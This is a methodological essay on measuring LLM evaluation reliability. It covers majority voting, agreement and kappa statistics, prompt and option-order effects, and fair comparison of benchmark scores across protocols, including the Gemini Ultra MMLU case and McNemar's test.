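Majority voting has more room to raise accuracy on harder questions. In Althoubi's study, eight votes still raised the reasoning models' accuracy by an average of 9.2 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 5.3 points on GPQA Diamond. Both gains were larger than those of the models without reasoning.

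Most of the benefit, however, comes from the first few votes. Gui and colleagues examined stored answers from Qwen3.6-35B and from gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with up to ten options. Accuracy with nine votes was between 39% and 66%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but increasing to 17 votes added only 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points. After nine votes, the most common answer usually no longer changed, and the remaining errors were mostly on questions where that answer was wrong.

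### The most common answer and the typical run

With enough votes, a voted score is the share of items on which the model's most common answer is correct. This can be far from the accuracy a user gets by asking each question once. Llama-3.2-1B had a voted accuracy of 45% on MATH-500, but a single run was right only about 27% of the time.

The voted score also depends on choices that a single run doesn't involve. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) say every voting rule should specify what happens in a tie and what it returns if no run has a readable answer.

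The way unreadable answers are counted can greatly change the accuracy of a majority vote. Gui and colleagues scored stored runs from older models, and 22.6% of the runs had no usable answer. On some tasks, accuracy changed by as much as 49 points depending on whether these runs were left out of the vote or counted as votes for the same wrong answer. In the second case, the unreadable runs could together outnumber the votes for any other answer. Where such runs were rare, as on SuperGPQA, the choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

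A moderator who will take a vote on every message needs the voted score, but one whose chat software will send each message to the model only once needs the average accuracy of the individual runs. Five runs on each of 300 messages provide both figures, because the moderator can score either the 300 majority labels or all 1,500 individual labels.

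## Majority voting as a measure of stability

Running the model five times on each message also shows how stable its decisions are, but a majority vote discards this information. A message that the model labels "threat" in three of five runs gets the same voted label as one labeled "threat" in all five. To measure stability, an evaluator has to keep the individual labels. The evaluator can then calculate the vote share, which is the share of runs that gave the winning label, and the agreement, which is how often two runs on the same message give the same label.

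Voting makes decisions more repeatable, but it helps least with the messages that need it most. Suppose each run has a probability of 0.6 of labelling a message "threat". Two runs agree if both give "threat" (0.36) or neither does (0.16), so they agree 52% of the time. A vote over three runs returns "threat" 64.8% of the time, and two such votes agree 54% of the time, which is hardly better. The same calculation for other probabilities and a larger vote gives these figures:

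| Chance that a run gives "threat" | Two single runs agree | Two three-run votes agree | Two eleven-run votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 54% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 95% | 99.9% |

If a paper reports only "a majority vote over three runs", readers can't tell whether the model's decisions were close to a coin toss or nearly always the same.

### Agreement by chance

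Raw agreement looks high whenever one label is rare. Suppose two runs each label 5% of messages "threat" at random. Both give "not a threat" on 90.25% of the messages and "threat" on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. For $N$ items with $n$ runs each, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of runs that gave item $i$ the label $j$, and let $p_j$ be the share of all runs that gave label $j$. Then

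$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the average agreement between pairs of runs, calculated like Althoubi's collision index but over all runs instead of only the wrong ones. A message with a four-to-one split contributes $(4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0)/(5 \times 4)$, or 0.6. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if every run drew its labels at random with the observed frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two random runs, $\bar{P}$ and $P_e$ are both 0.905, so kappa is zero.

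If two runs agree on 97% of the messages, kappa is 0.68 when each run labels 5% of messages "threat" and 0.94 when each labels half of them "threat". The same raw agreement can therefore mean quite different things in a quiet chat and in a hostile one. Kappa doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so a program that labelled every message containing "kill" as a threat would have a kappa of 1 between runs.

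### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Repeated runs often differ even with greedy decoding, and *BT-APE* names graphics processors and the way servers batch requests as causes. A processor rounds each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order can depend on what else the server is handling. If the two likeliest tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

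Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At a temperature of zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most changes in wording did not affect the label. The label varied across the five replies for 5.1% of requests with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen, within a range of 5% to 12% for the four models. At a temperature of 1, the label varied for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model.

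Some of this variation came from Haiku, the model that labelled the replies. For 154 requests, Qwen's five replies were identical to the last character, but Haiku labelled them inconsistently in 9 cases. So at least 9 of the 81 requests counted as unstable for Qwen at temperature zero had in fact produced identical replies. If Haiku was equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, its labelling could account for about 51 of the 81, though those replies may have been easier or harder to label. Larsen did not set a temperature for Haiku, so it ran at the default of 1. An evaluator who uses a second model to parse replies needs to check that model's stability too.

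High agreement at temperature zero also can't show how close a decision was. If the first token decides the label and "threat" has a probability of 0.51 for one message and 0.99 for another, greedy decoding returns "threat" almost every time for both. Repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would easily distinguish them.

### Flip rates and how many runs to take

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks and pick the better one. Each model judged each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same pair. The medians were lower, at 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, because most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. At a temperature of zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

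Yagubyan suggests that the server's computations explain the variation at temperature zero. The order of the two answers is at least as likely a cause, because the study randomised it from one trial to the next. A model that always picks the answer shown first would change its verdict about half the time, even if it gave the same output every time it saw the same prompt. GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one task at temperature zero. Running one set of trials with the order fixed and another with it reversed would separate order effects from noise.

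Yagubyan defines "flip rate" as the share of runs that depart from the majority label, while Larsen defines it as the share of items with at least one such departure. If a model gives "threat" with probability 0.9 on every message, about 10% of its runs will depart from the usual label, but about 41% of messages will have at least one departure in five runs. Larsen's measure rises with the number of runs, so it can be compared only between studies that used the same number.

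Both studies estimate how many runs an evaluator needs for a reliable vote. Yagubyan compared votes from fewer runs with the verdict from all 50. A single run matched that verdict 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and eleven runs 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 runs to match the verdict 90% of the time.

Larsen used the majority vote of only five runs as the reference for each temperature. At a temperature of 1, a single run from Llama matched it 90.3% of the time, three runs 94.8% and five runs 100%. The five-run figure is 100% by construction, as Larsen notes in the table, because it compares the five runs with themselves, so it doesn't show that five runs are enough. If a message has a 0.6 chance of being labelled "threat" on each run, two separate five-run votes would agree only 57% of the time.

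The figure for a single run is also too high, because each run counts towards the majority it is compared with. With the same message, a run would match the majority of its own set of five 70% of the time, but the majority of a fresh set only 54%. An evaluator can avoid this by collecting ten runs, splitting them into two sets of five, and comparing the two majority votes.

### Two studies that vote over three runs

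*BT-APE* uses a three-run vote at temperature zero for every protocol it compares, from zero-shot prompting to automatically edited prompts. The vote is meant to keep chance fluctuations from misdirecting the prompt search, because the editing program returns to an earlier prompt when three new ones in a row fail to improve the F1 score. Using the same vote for every protocol also keeps the comparison fair. But a voted F1 score is not evidence of stability, because it would be the same whether the three runs always agreed or often split two to one.

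Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, also used three runs, but reported the agreement between them as well as the majority vote. Six models sorted 428 reports from software projects into bugs caused by the project's own code, bugs caused by something outside it, and reports that did not describe a bug. Each model was tested with three prompts, giving 18 combinations, all at a temperature of 0.2. Across the combinations, all three runs gave the same label to between 81.5% and 97.2% of the reports (89.5% on average), and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.804 to 0.963.

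These figures are evidence that the decisions were stable for each prompt at that low temperature. The paper also states that at least two of the three runs agreed on 98.8% to 100% of the reports, but this is much weaker evidence. With three equally likely labels, three random guesses would include a matching pair 78% of the time, and with two labels they always would.

The decisions were much more stable than accurate. The accuracy of the majority vote ranged from 70.6% to 81.5%, and across all combinations about 24.3% of the chosen labels were wrong. The three runs gave different labels for only 10.5% of the reports. So even if the majority label was wrong in every one of those cases, about 14% of the reports must still have received the same wrong label three times.

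Stability also varied by label. All three runs agreed on 94.1% of the bugs in a project's own code but only 80.1% of those with an outside cause, which the models misclassified about half the time. In a chat where few messages are threats, overall agreement could be high even if the runs often disagreed on the actual threats. Reporting agreement separately for each true label would show this.

### Right on average and right every time

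Another way to combine accuracy with stability is to count the questions that a model answers correctly in at least a set number of runs. Meincke and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, running each question 100 times at a temperature of zero. They used three thresholds, counting a question as passed if the model was right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. They suggest the strictest threshold for uses that tolerate no errors, and the lowest for users who would ask repeatedly and take the majority answer.

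With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate was 17.7 percentage points higher at the 51% threshold than at the 100% threshold. Its answers therefore varied on at least 17.7% of the questions, even at temperature zero.

GPT-4o was only about 5 percentage points above 25% at the strictest threshold, which requires a correct answer in all 100 runs. Meincke and colleagues describe this as no significant improvement over a random guess, which understates the model's performance. Someone who guessed afresh in each run would almost never meet that threshold, so they would score close to 0%. The 25% baseline would only suit someone who guessed once per question and then repeated that answer.

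*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared chain-of-thought prompts with requests for a direct answer, using 25 runs for each question. Among five models without built-in reasoning, the chain-of-thought prompt generally raised average accuracy, by up to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share of questions answered correctly in all 25 runs rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell significantly for the other three models, by as much as 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

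Both results can hold because a chain of thought may help on hard questions while adding occasional errors on easy ones. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all 25 runs and another in none. Its average is 50%, and it passes one question at the 100% threshold. If a chain of thought changes these counts to 23 and 15, the average rises to 76%, but the model passes neither question.

The 100% threshold is sensitive to rare errors. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 78% chance of answering correctly in all 25 runs but only a 37% chance in all 100, so studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable at this threshold. A single unreadable reply could also fail a question if the scorer counts it as wrong, and longer replies give the parser more chances to misread the answer. The results are still useful for anyone who needs the same correct answer every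 time, because average accuracy alone would have led them to choose the less dependable prompt.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the model

Repeating a prompt shows only whether the model gives the same answer to the same words. A second moderator would word the instruction differently and might use another model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring agreement separately over repeated runs, over several wordings and over several models, with the number of each planned in advance. A model can easily score high on one of these measures and low on another.

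In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) tested the effect of prompt wording by having models sort 500 questions by the type of answer expected, such as a person, a number or a location. Liu used 20 prompts, half formal and half conversational, all at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt. On average, two prompts led to the same label for 71% of the questions. An evaluator who repeated just one of these prompts at temperature zero would probably have seen far higher agreement and concluded that the labels were stable.

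Voting over several wordings raised the agreement. Liu found that votes over sets of five prompts agreed on nearly 90% of the questions, and votes over sets of ten agreed on about 95%. The second figure is probably too high, because two random sets of ten from a pool of only 20 prompts share five on average. The two prompts quoted in the paper's results list the labels without defining them, and definitions might have prevented some of the disagreement.

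Liu also had the models grade 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Only about 30% of the grades were exactly right, and Liu describes the models as showing "stubborn consistency", meaning that they reach the same wrong answer however the prompt is worded. The data support this only weakly, because two prompts led to the same grade for only 46% to 71% of the statements, depending on the pair. The average score, which gave partial credit for near misses, stayed nearly constant at about 0.76 for GPT-4o mini and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the six grades are evenly spaced, always choosing a middle grade would score 0.70 on this set. The average can therefore stay steady while many individual answers change, as it did in the earlier comparison of two openings by Meincke and colleagues.

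In the judging study, Yagubyan reworded the instruction for ten tasks and took a majority over 20 runs for each wording. The winner changed in 5 of 20 comparisons, though chance could explain some of the changes on close calls. The two models' majority verdicts also differed on 7 of the 29 tasks, including three where GPT-4.1-mini's verdict was a tie and GPT-4o-mini's was not. Voting over repeated runs can't remove either kind of disagreement, because every run in a vote uses the same wording and model.

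Disagreement between models can be informative. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took a two-label task from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models and three people label the same 100 texts per study. They measured agreement among the people with Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected from the label frequencies}}$$

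The models disagreed more on texts that people also disagreed about. When the researchers clarified vague instructions, agreement increased both among people and between people and models. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts and rules. If several models disagree about "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending", a moderator should check whether the definition of a threat covers jokes before concluding that a model is faulty.

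### From agreement to correctness

An answer that a model gives 45 times out of 50 is stable, but it can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts correctness, using 265,000 runs collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. They sent questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME to three GPT-4.1 models, 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The rank correlation between the vote share and whether the majority answer was right was positive for every combination of model, prompt type and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

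The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent. In 77% of its sets of 50 runs on GPQA, at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets, only 4 percentage points less than the 52% error rate across all its GPQA sets, so it was wrong in about 65% of the sets with less agreement. Vote share was therefore more useful for flagging likely errors than for confirming answers.

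On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 48% of all sets and 36% of those with at least 80% agreement. Its vote share was more informative even though its answers agreed less often. In another comparison, a chain-of-thought prompt lowered GPT-4.1 mini's error rate in high-agreement sets from 39% to 28%. Written reasoning may make agreement somewhat more trustworthy, though its effect on the correlation was small and uncertain.

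These models have no built-in reasoning mode and are well behind current ones. Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models that reasoned before answering, with 48 GPQA questions and ten runs each. When at least 80% of the runs agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time. The sample is too small to rank the models, but the results suggest that the problem also affects models that reason before answering.

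Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted a model's error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the greedy answer were all wrong and had the same meaning. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be ones that asking the same question again can't expose.

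Tan and colleagues also found that a method that uses variation among answers to detect errors did about as well as guessing, or worse, on self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, since these errors show no variation.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study why runs agree on wrong answers. For each set of runs on a question, they used the other sets to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer, and then simulated independent runs with those probabilities. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in sets with a wrong majority. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, it reproduced 59% to 78%.

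When 45 of 50 runs choose the same wrong option, the main reason is usually that each run has a high chance of choosing it. Another 50 runs would measure that chance more precisely but provide no new evidence about the right answer.

A second model provides better evidence if its errors differ from the first model's. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Ding's results for multiple-choice questions are less encouraging, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right. But two models that are both wrong are more likely to agree when there are only three wrong options, and with two labels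 they always agree.

### Shuffling the options

Runs may also agree because the model favours a position in the list of options. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered every question 50 times in each of three orders, the original and two shuffled ones. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose "D" only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there.

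This is fairly strong evidence that some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. But shuffling lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, which a simple preference for certain letters can't fully explain. The correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters, so such a preference should have lowered accuracy about as much before the shuffle as after it. The training data may have included some of the questions with their options in the original order, or the drop may be partly chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (35% to 65% before the shuffle and 19% to 41% after).

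The moderator's prompt also has an order, since it names "threat" before "not a threat". Sending each message five times with this order and five times with the labels reversed would show whether the order affects the answers. If the model labels the spoiler message "threat" all five times in one order and "not a threat" all five times in the other, the answers within each set agree perfectly, but the model's classification of the message isn't stable.

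### What voting still achieves

Voting is still useful, because a moderator has good reason to want two people who send the same message to get the same decision, even before anyone knows which decision is right. Three runs are enough to make a real difference when the chance of "threat" is 0.9, but when it is 0.6, each vote would need about 90 runs for two votes to agree 95% of the time. Sending such close calls to a person is cheaper and probably better.

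Voting can also bring labels closer to those of human experts. Camuffo and colleagues cite work by Doshi and colleagues in which language models evaluated business models. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combined evaluations were closer to the experts' judgements. These combined several models, prompts and assigned roles, so errors specific to one of them could cancel out. A vote over repeated runs of one prompt lacks this variety and mainly removes random variation. If a model usually mistakes a group of friends' habitual insults for threats, voting will make it do so more consistently.

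Checking for agreement between runs can also save computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the runs reach a clear consensus. The rule needed an average of 19.8 runs instead of 50, and the majority answers were wrong just as often. It works because further runs would rarely have changed the majority answer, whether or not that answer was right.

### What to report

An evaluator who claims stability should report the number of runs, the temperature, the share of items on which all runs agreed, and kappa. If a label such as "threat" is rare, the evaluator should also report agreement separately for each true label. The evaluator should state whether unreadable replies counted as a separate label, and whether anything besides the model's output could vary between runs, such as the order of the options or the labels assigned by a second model. To claim stability across other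 wordings or models, the evaluator needs to test those and report their agreement separately.

The accuracy of unanimous decisions belongs next to these figures, because readers are most likely to mistake agreement for correctness when all the runs agree. For the chat, the report might read, "We sent each of 300 messages five times at a temperature of 1, with the same prompt. Accuracy was 91.3% for single runs and 92.0% for the vote. All five runs agreed on 270 messages, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.79. The voted label was wrong on 14 of these 270 messages and on 10 of the other 30." The moderator could then find 10 of the 24 errors by rereading only the 30 messages with split votes, but would have to check the 270 unanimous ones to find the other 14.

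## Comparing scores obtained under different protocols

In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest of its new Gemini models, had scored 90.0% on MMLU. GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, and the test's creators had estimated that human experts would score 89.8%. Ultra's score came from 32 chains of thought per question, while GPT-4's came from a single answer after five demonstrations. When Ultra was also tested with five demonstrations, it scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

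### Thirty-two chains against one answer

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the procedure behind the 90.0%. The model writes 32 chains of thought for a question. If enough of them agree on an answer, that answer counts. Otherwise the evaluator discards the chains and uses the model's greedy answer without a chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement for each model on separate validation questions. It also put GPT-4 through the same procedure, so the report allows four comparisons:

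| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations (GPT-4's score as OpenAI reported it) | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| 32 chains, always using the vote | 85.0% | 87.3% | −2.3 |
| 32 chains, with the greedy answer as a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |

Ultra leads only in the last row, which is also the only one where it beats the human experts.

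It may seem odd that switching between a method with 84.0% and one with 85.0% can give 90.0%. This works if the two methods fail on different questions. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which too few chains agree. The fallback changes the decision only on those questions, so

$$90.0 - 85.0 = s \times (\text{greedy accuracy} - \text{vote accuracy on those questions})$$

If $s$ were 40%, greedy answers would have to be 12.5 points more accurate than the vote on that 40% of questions, and the vote would have to be 10 points more accurate than greedy answers on the other 60%. For GPT-4, the fallback added nothing to the gain from the chains.

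Google disclosed all this. In its report, it printed the five-shot scores directly below the headline ones and explained the fallback in a note. On its launch page, it labelled GPT-4's 86.4% as "5-shot" and warned that the earlier models' evaluations "use different prompting techniques". But a reader who saw only the two headline scores would have inferred a 3.6-point lead that no single protocol produced. Comparing 90.0% with 87.3% was fairer and still favoured Ultra, but Google used the procedure that gave Ultra its highest accuracy, and one chosen to suit GPT-4 might have favoured GPT-4.

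The report also mixes protocols on GSM8K, as it does on MMLU, listing nine models under five protocols that range from zero-shot prompting to a vote over 32 runs. In the Hugging Face forum post *Gemini vs. GPT4*, patrickvonplaten listed only the four benchmarks with comparable set-ups. Gemini and GPT-4 were within half a point of each other on two, and GPT-4 led on the other two.

Models tested with the same number of demonstrations may still differ in how much training they have had on material related to the benchmark. GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra on HellaSwag by 95.3% to 87.8% with ten demonstrations each. Google found that after a hundred extra training steps on web extracts related to HellaSwag's training set, Ultra scored 96.0% to GPT-4's 92.3% with one demonstration each.

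### A retest with the same prompts

Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, gave every model the same prompts. Ultra was not yet public, so they tested the smaller Gemini Pro against two OpenAI models and Mixtral, an open model. They used greedy decoding and no votes, because 32 chains per question would have cost too much. These are the results on MMLU's 14,042 questions, with five demonstrations throughout:

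| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5% | 79.0% | −1.5 |
| Mixtral | 68.8% | 59.6% | −9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.8% | 70.1% | +2.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.2% | 62.1% | −3.1 |

Mixtral was the best of the three weaker models when the models answered directly and the worst when they used a chain of thought. Testing every model with the same protocol therefore removes one source of unfairness but doesn't determine which model is better, because the ranking depends on the protocol chosen.

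Akter and colleagues changed the parser along with the prompt. They read only the first character of a direct answer and marked it wrong if it wasn't a letter. When they couldn't extract an answer from a chain-of-thought reply, they recorded "C", which would be right about a quarter of the time if the correct letters were evenly spread. The share of each model's replies that couldn't be parsed would show how much of Mixtral's drop came from the format of its replies.

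They also switched off Gemini's safety filters, a setting few readers would think of as part of a protocol. With the filters on, Gemini Pro responded to only 28% of the questions on human sexuality.

A protocol's name also leaves many details of the test unspecified. In Google's table, Gemini Pro scored 71.8% with five demonstrations and GPT-3.5 scored 70%. Akter and colleagues also used five demonstrations but got 65.2% for Gemini Pro and 67.8% for GPT-3.5, reversing the order. They attribute their lower scores to the models' sensitivity to the prompt, though the versions of GPT-3.5 may also have differed.

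### A vote over four wordings

Comparisons between protocols on a single model have the same problem. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* reports three scores for each Llama model: the average over four prompts, a vote over the same four, and a chain of thought. One of its two collections, Args.me, holds arguments from three debate websites, which the model labels "for" or "against". Averaging the detailed results for Llama 3.1 70B over the three sites gives this picture:

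| Protocol | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt 1: short question, answer in words | 84.7% |
| Prompt 2: longer question, answer as a letter | 88.8% |
| Prompt 3: longer question, answer in words | 85.1% |
| Prompt 4: short question, answer as a letter | 60.2% |
| Average of the four prompts | about 80% |
| Vote over the four prompts | 85.7% |
| Chain of thought | 75.8% |

The vote beats the average prompt by nearly 6 points, mostly because prompt 4 lowers the average. The other three prompts average 86.2%, slightly more than the vote, so the gap is weak evidence that combining answers improves the model's judgement. The vote did protect the result from one bad prompt, which is useful because without labelled data nobody would have known which prompt was bad. Each decision took eight replies instead of one, because the study used four prompts and asked the model to rate its certainty after each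 answer to break ties.

The chain of thought appears to lower accuracy by about 4 points, but this figure also depends on prompt 4. The chain-of-thought prompt opens with the same question as prompt 1 and scores 9 points lower, yet it scores almost 16 points higher than prompt 4. To measure the effect of written reasoning, an evaluator needs to test the same wording with and without the request for reasoning.

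The items also differed. The chain-of-thought prompt ran on a random 2,000 arguments from each site, while the direct prompts for the Llama models ran on all 13,000 to 21,000 arguments from each site. Random sampling adds noise to the comparison but doesn't bias it. The evaluator could have removed this noise without running the models again by rescoring the direct answers on the same 2,000 arguments.

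For the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, whether reasoning helped depends on how unreadable replies are scored. On one of the three sites, the parser could not read 545 of the model's 2,000 chain-of-thought replies. The reported accuracy is 40.7%, which is worse than guessing and consistent with counting unreadable replies as wrong. Of the readable replies, 55.9% were correct, more than with any of the direct prompts after the same adjustment. Excluding unreadable replies may overstate the model's accuracy, but much of the reported drop clearly comes from replies that did not end with a readable label.

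The study's zero-shot scores also include models with built-in reasoning, such as a version of Llama 3.3 70B with further training based on DeepSeek-R1. On UKP, the study's other collection, this version averaged 75.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama. But the original scored 76.8% when the prompt asked it to reason. The further-trained version's advantage may therefore come entirely from reasoning not indicated by the zero-shot label, rather than from being a better classifier.

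### One model behind a ten-point average

Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid (2026), in *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering*, had three open models sort 3,200 code changes from a database project into six types, such as "fix", "feature" and "test". Average accuracy was 43.1% zero-shot, 53.1% few-shot and 46.8% with a chain of thought. They conclude that models benefit strongly from representative examples. The individual accuracies don't support this for all three models:

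| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.6% | 61.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56.5% | 57.5% | 55.0% |

Examples added 28 points for Mistral and about 1 point for each of the others, so nearly all of the 10-point average gain comes from one model.

Mistral's few-shot result is itself suspicious. Its average precision of 0.382 and average F1 of 0.471 are almost identical to what a program would score by giving every code change the same label, if that label were right 61.5% of the time. The program's precision would be 0.615 for that label and zero for the rest. Weighting each label by how common it is gives an average precision of $0.615 \times 0.615 = 0.379$ and an average F1 of 0.469.

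But Al Hasan and colleagues describe their dataset as approximately balanced, and with six equally common labels, a program that always gave the same label would be right only about 17% of the time. So either the scored items were far from balanced or something went wrong in the scoring. If one label covered 61.5% of the items, always choosing it would beat every DeepSeek-R1 result in the table. A count of the labels each model gave would probably show which explanation is right.

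The few-shot prompt also drew on more labelled data. Al Hasan and colleagues chose clear and representative examples from the dataset and decided how many to use by experiment. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which reasons even without a chain-of-thought prompt, so its drop of about 1.5 points with that prompt doesn't measure the effect of reasoning.

### What else changes

Studies often change two things at once without pointing it out. For example, Karakaş and Şimşek tested a few-shot prompt that added examples and also restricted the answer to 1 or 0, so the restriction may account for part of the improvement. The table lists common comparisons and the controls that would separate such effects.

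| Comparison | Usual reading | What else can change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot minus zero-shot | The model learned from the examples | Answer format, labelled data used, unprompted reasoning | Same instruction and label list, plus a condition with shuffled labels |
| Chain of thought minus direct answer | Reasoning helped | Wording, tokens, unreadable replies, reasoning in the baseline | Same question and final line, a forced baseline where possible, reply lengths |
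| Vote minus one greedy run | Several opinions are better than one | Number of calls, temperature | The average accuracy of the runs in the vote |
| Vote over wordings minus the average prompt | Combining answers improves judgement | One bad prompt lowers the average | Every prompt's own score, and the best prompt as chosen on other data |
| Reasoning model minus ordinary model, both zero-shot | The first model classifies better | Reasoning before the answer | A chain of thought for the ordinary model, and tokens per item for both |
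| Model A under one protocol minus model B under another | Model A is better | Potentially everything | Both models under both protocols |

### Keeping the best of eight scores

Some evaluators try several protocols on each model and report the highest score. If they compare the protocols on the test items themselves, the reported score will usually be too high, because the highest score is partly due to chance.

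Suppose a model's true accuracy on chat messages is 80% under each of eight protocols. With 300 test messages, each score has a standard error $\sigma$ of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/300}$, or 2.3 percentage points. On average, the best of $k$ scores exceeds the true accuracy by about

$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores, which is positive because a hard set of messages lowers all of them. The factor $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, 0.56 for two draws and 1.42 for eight. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the best of eight protocols will appear to score about 82.3%. An equally good rival tested with only one protocol will average 80%, so it will appear about 2.3 points worse.

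Giving both models eight attempts makes the comparison fairer, but both scores remain too high, especially for the model whose scores vary more from one protocol to the next. The excess shrinks as the test set grows, and would be only about a third of a point on a test with as many items as MMLU.

The remedy, as with tuned prompts, is to measure the final score on new messages. Google followed this rule when it set the level of agreement on validation questions, but the best of the four argument prompts was identified only from the test results. With over 13,000 arguments per site, luck adds little to that prompt's 88.8%, but nobody could have known to choose it without labels.

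### Pairing the decisions

Suppose protocol A labels 240 of 300 messages correctly and protocol B labels 252 correctly, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the two scores came from different sets of messages, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points, and a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Since both protocols labelled the same messages, the evaluator can do better by looking only at those on which exactly one of them was right. Messages that both got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only B got right and $c$ the number that only A got right. Then

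$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

If $b$ is 20 and $c$ is 8, the standard error is 1.8 points. A fair coin would split 28 messages at least this unevenly about 3.6% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that B is better. If $b$ is 50 and $c$ is 38, the two scores are the same, but the standard error is 3.1 points and a fair coin would split the 88 messages at least this unevenly 24% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, requires each protocol's decision on every message, which is a good reason to publish those decisions.

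In the Carnegie Mellon retest, Mixtral led GPT-3.5 by 1.06 points, or 149 questions, when both models answered directly. If exactly one of the two models was right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.4 points, and chance in the choice of questions would be unlikely to explain the lead. The lead could still depend on the prompt, and a paired test on one prompt can't detect that.

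When a protocol includes several runs, the evaluator should average them for each message before comparing scores, because five runs on one message are not five independent messages. Messages from the same conversation also tend to resemble each other, so evaluators usually redraw whole conversations at random thousands of times and see how much the difference in scores varies.

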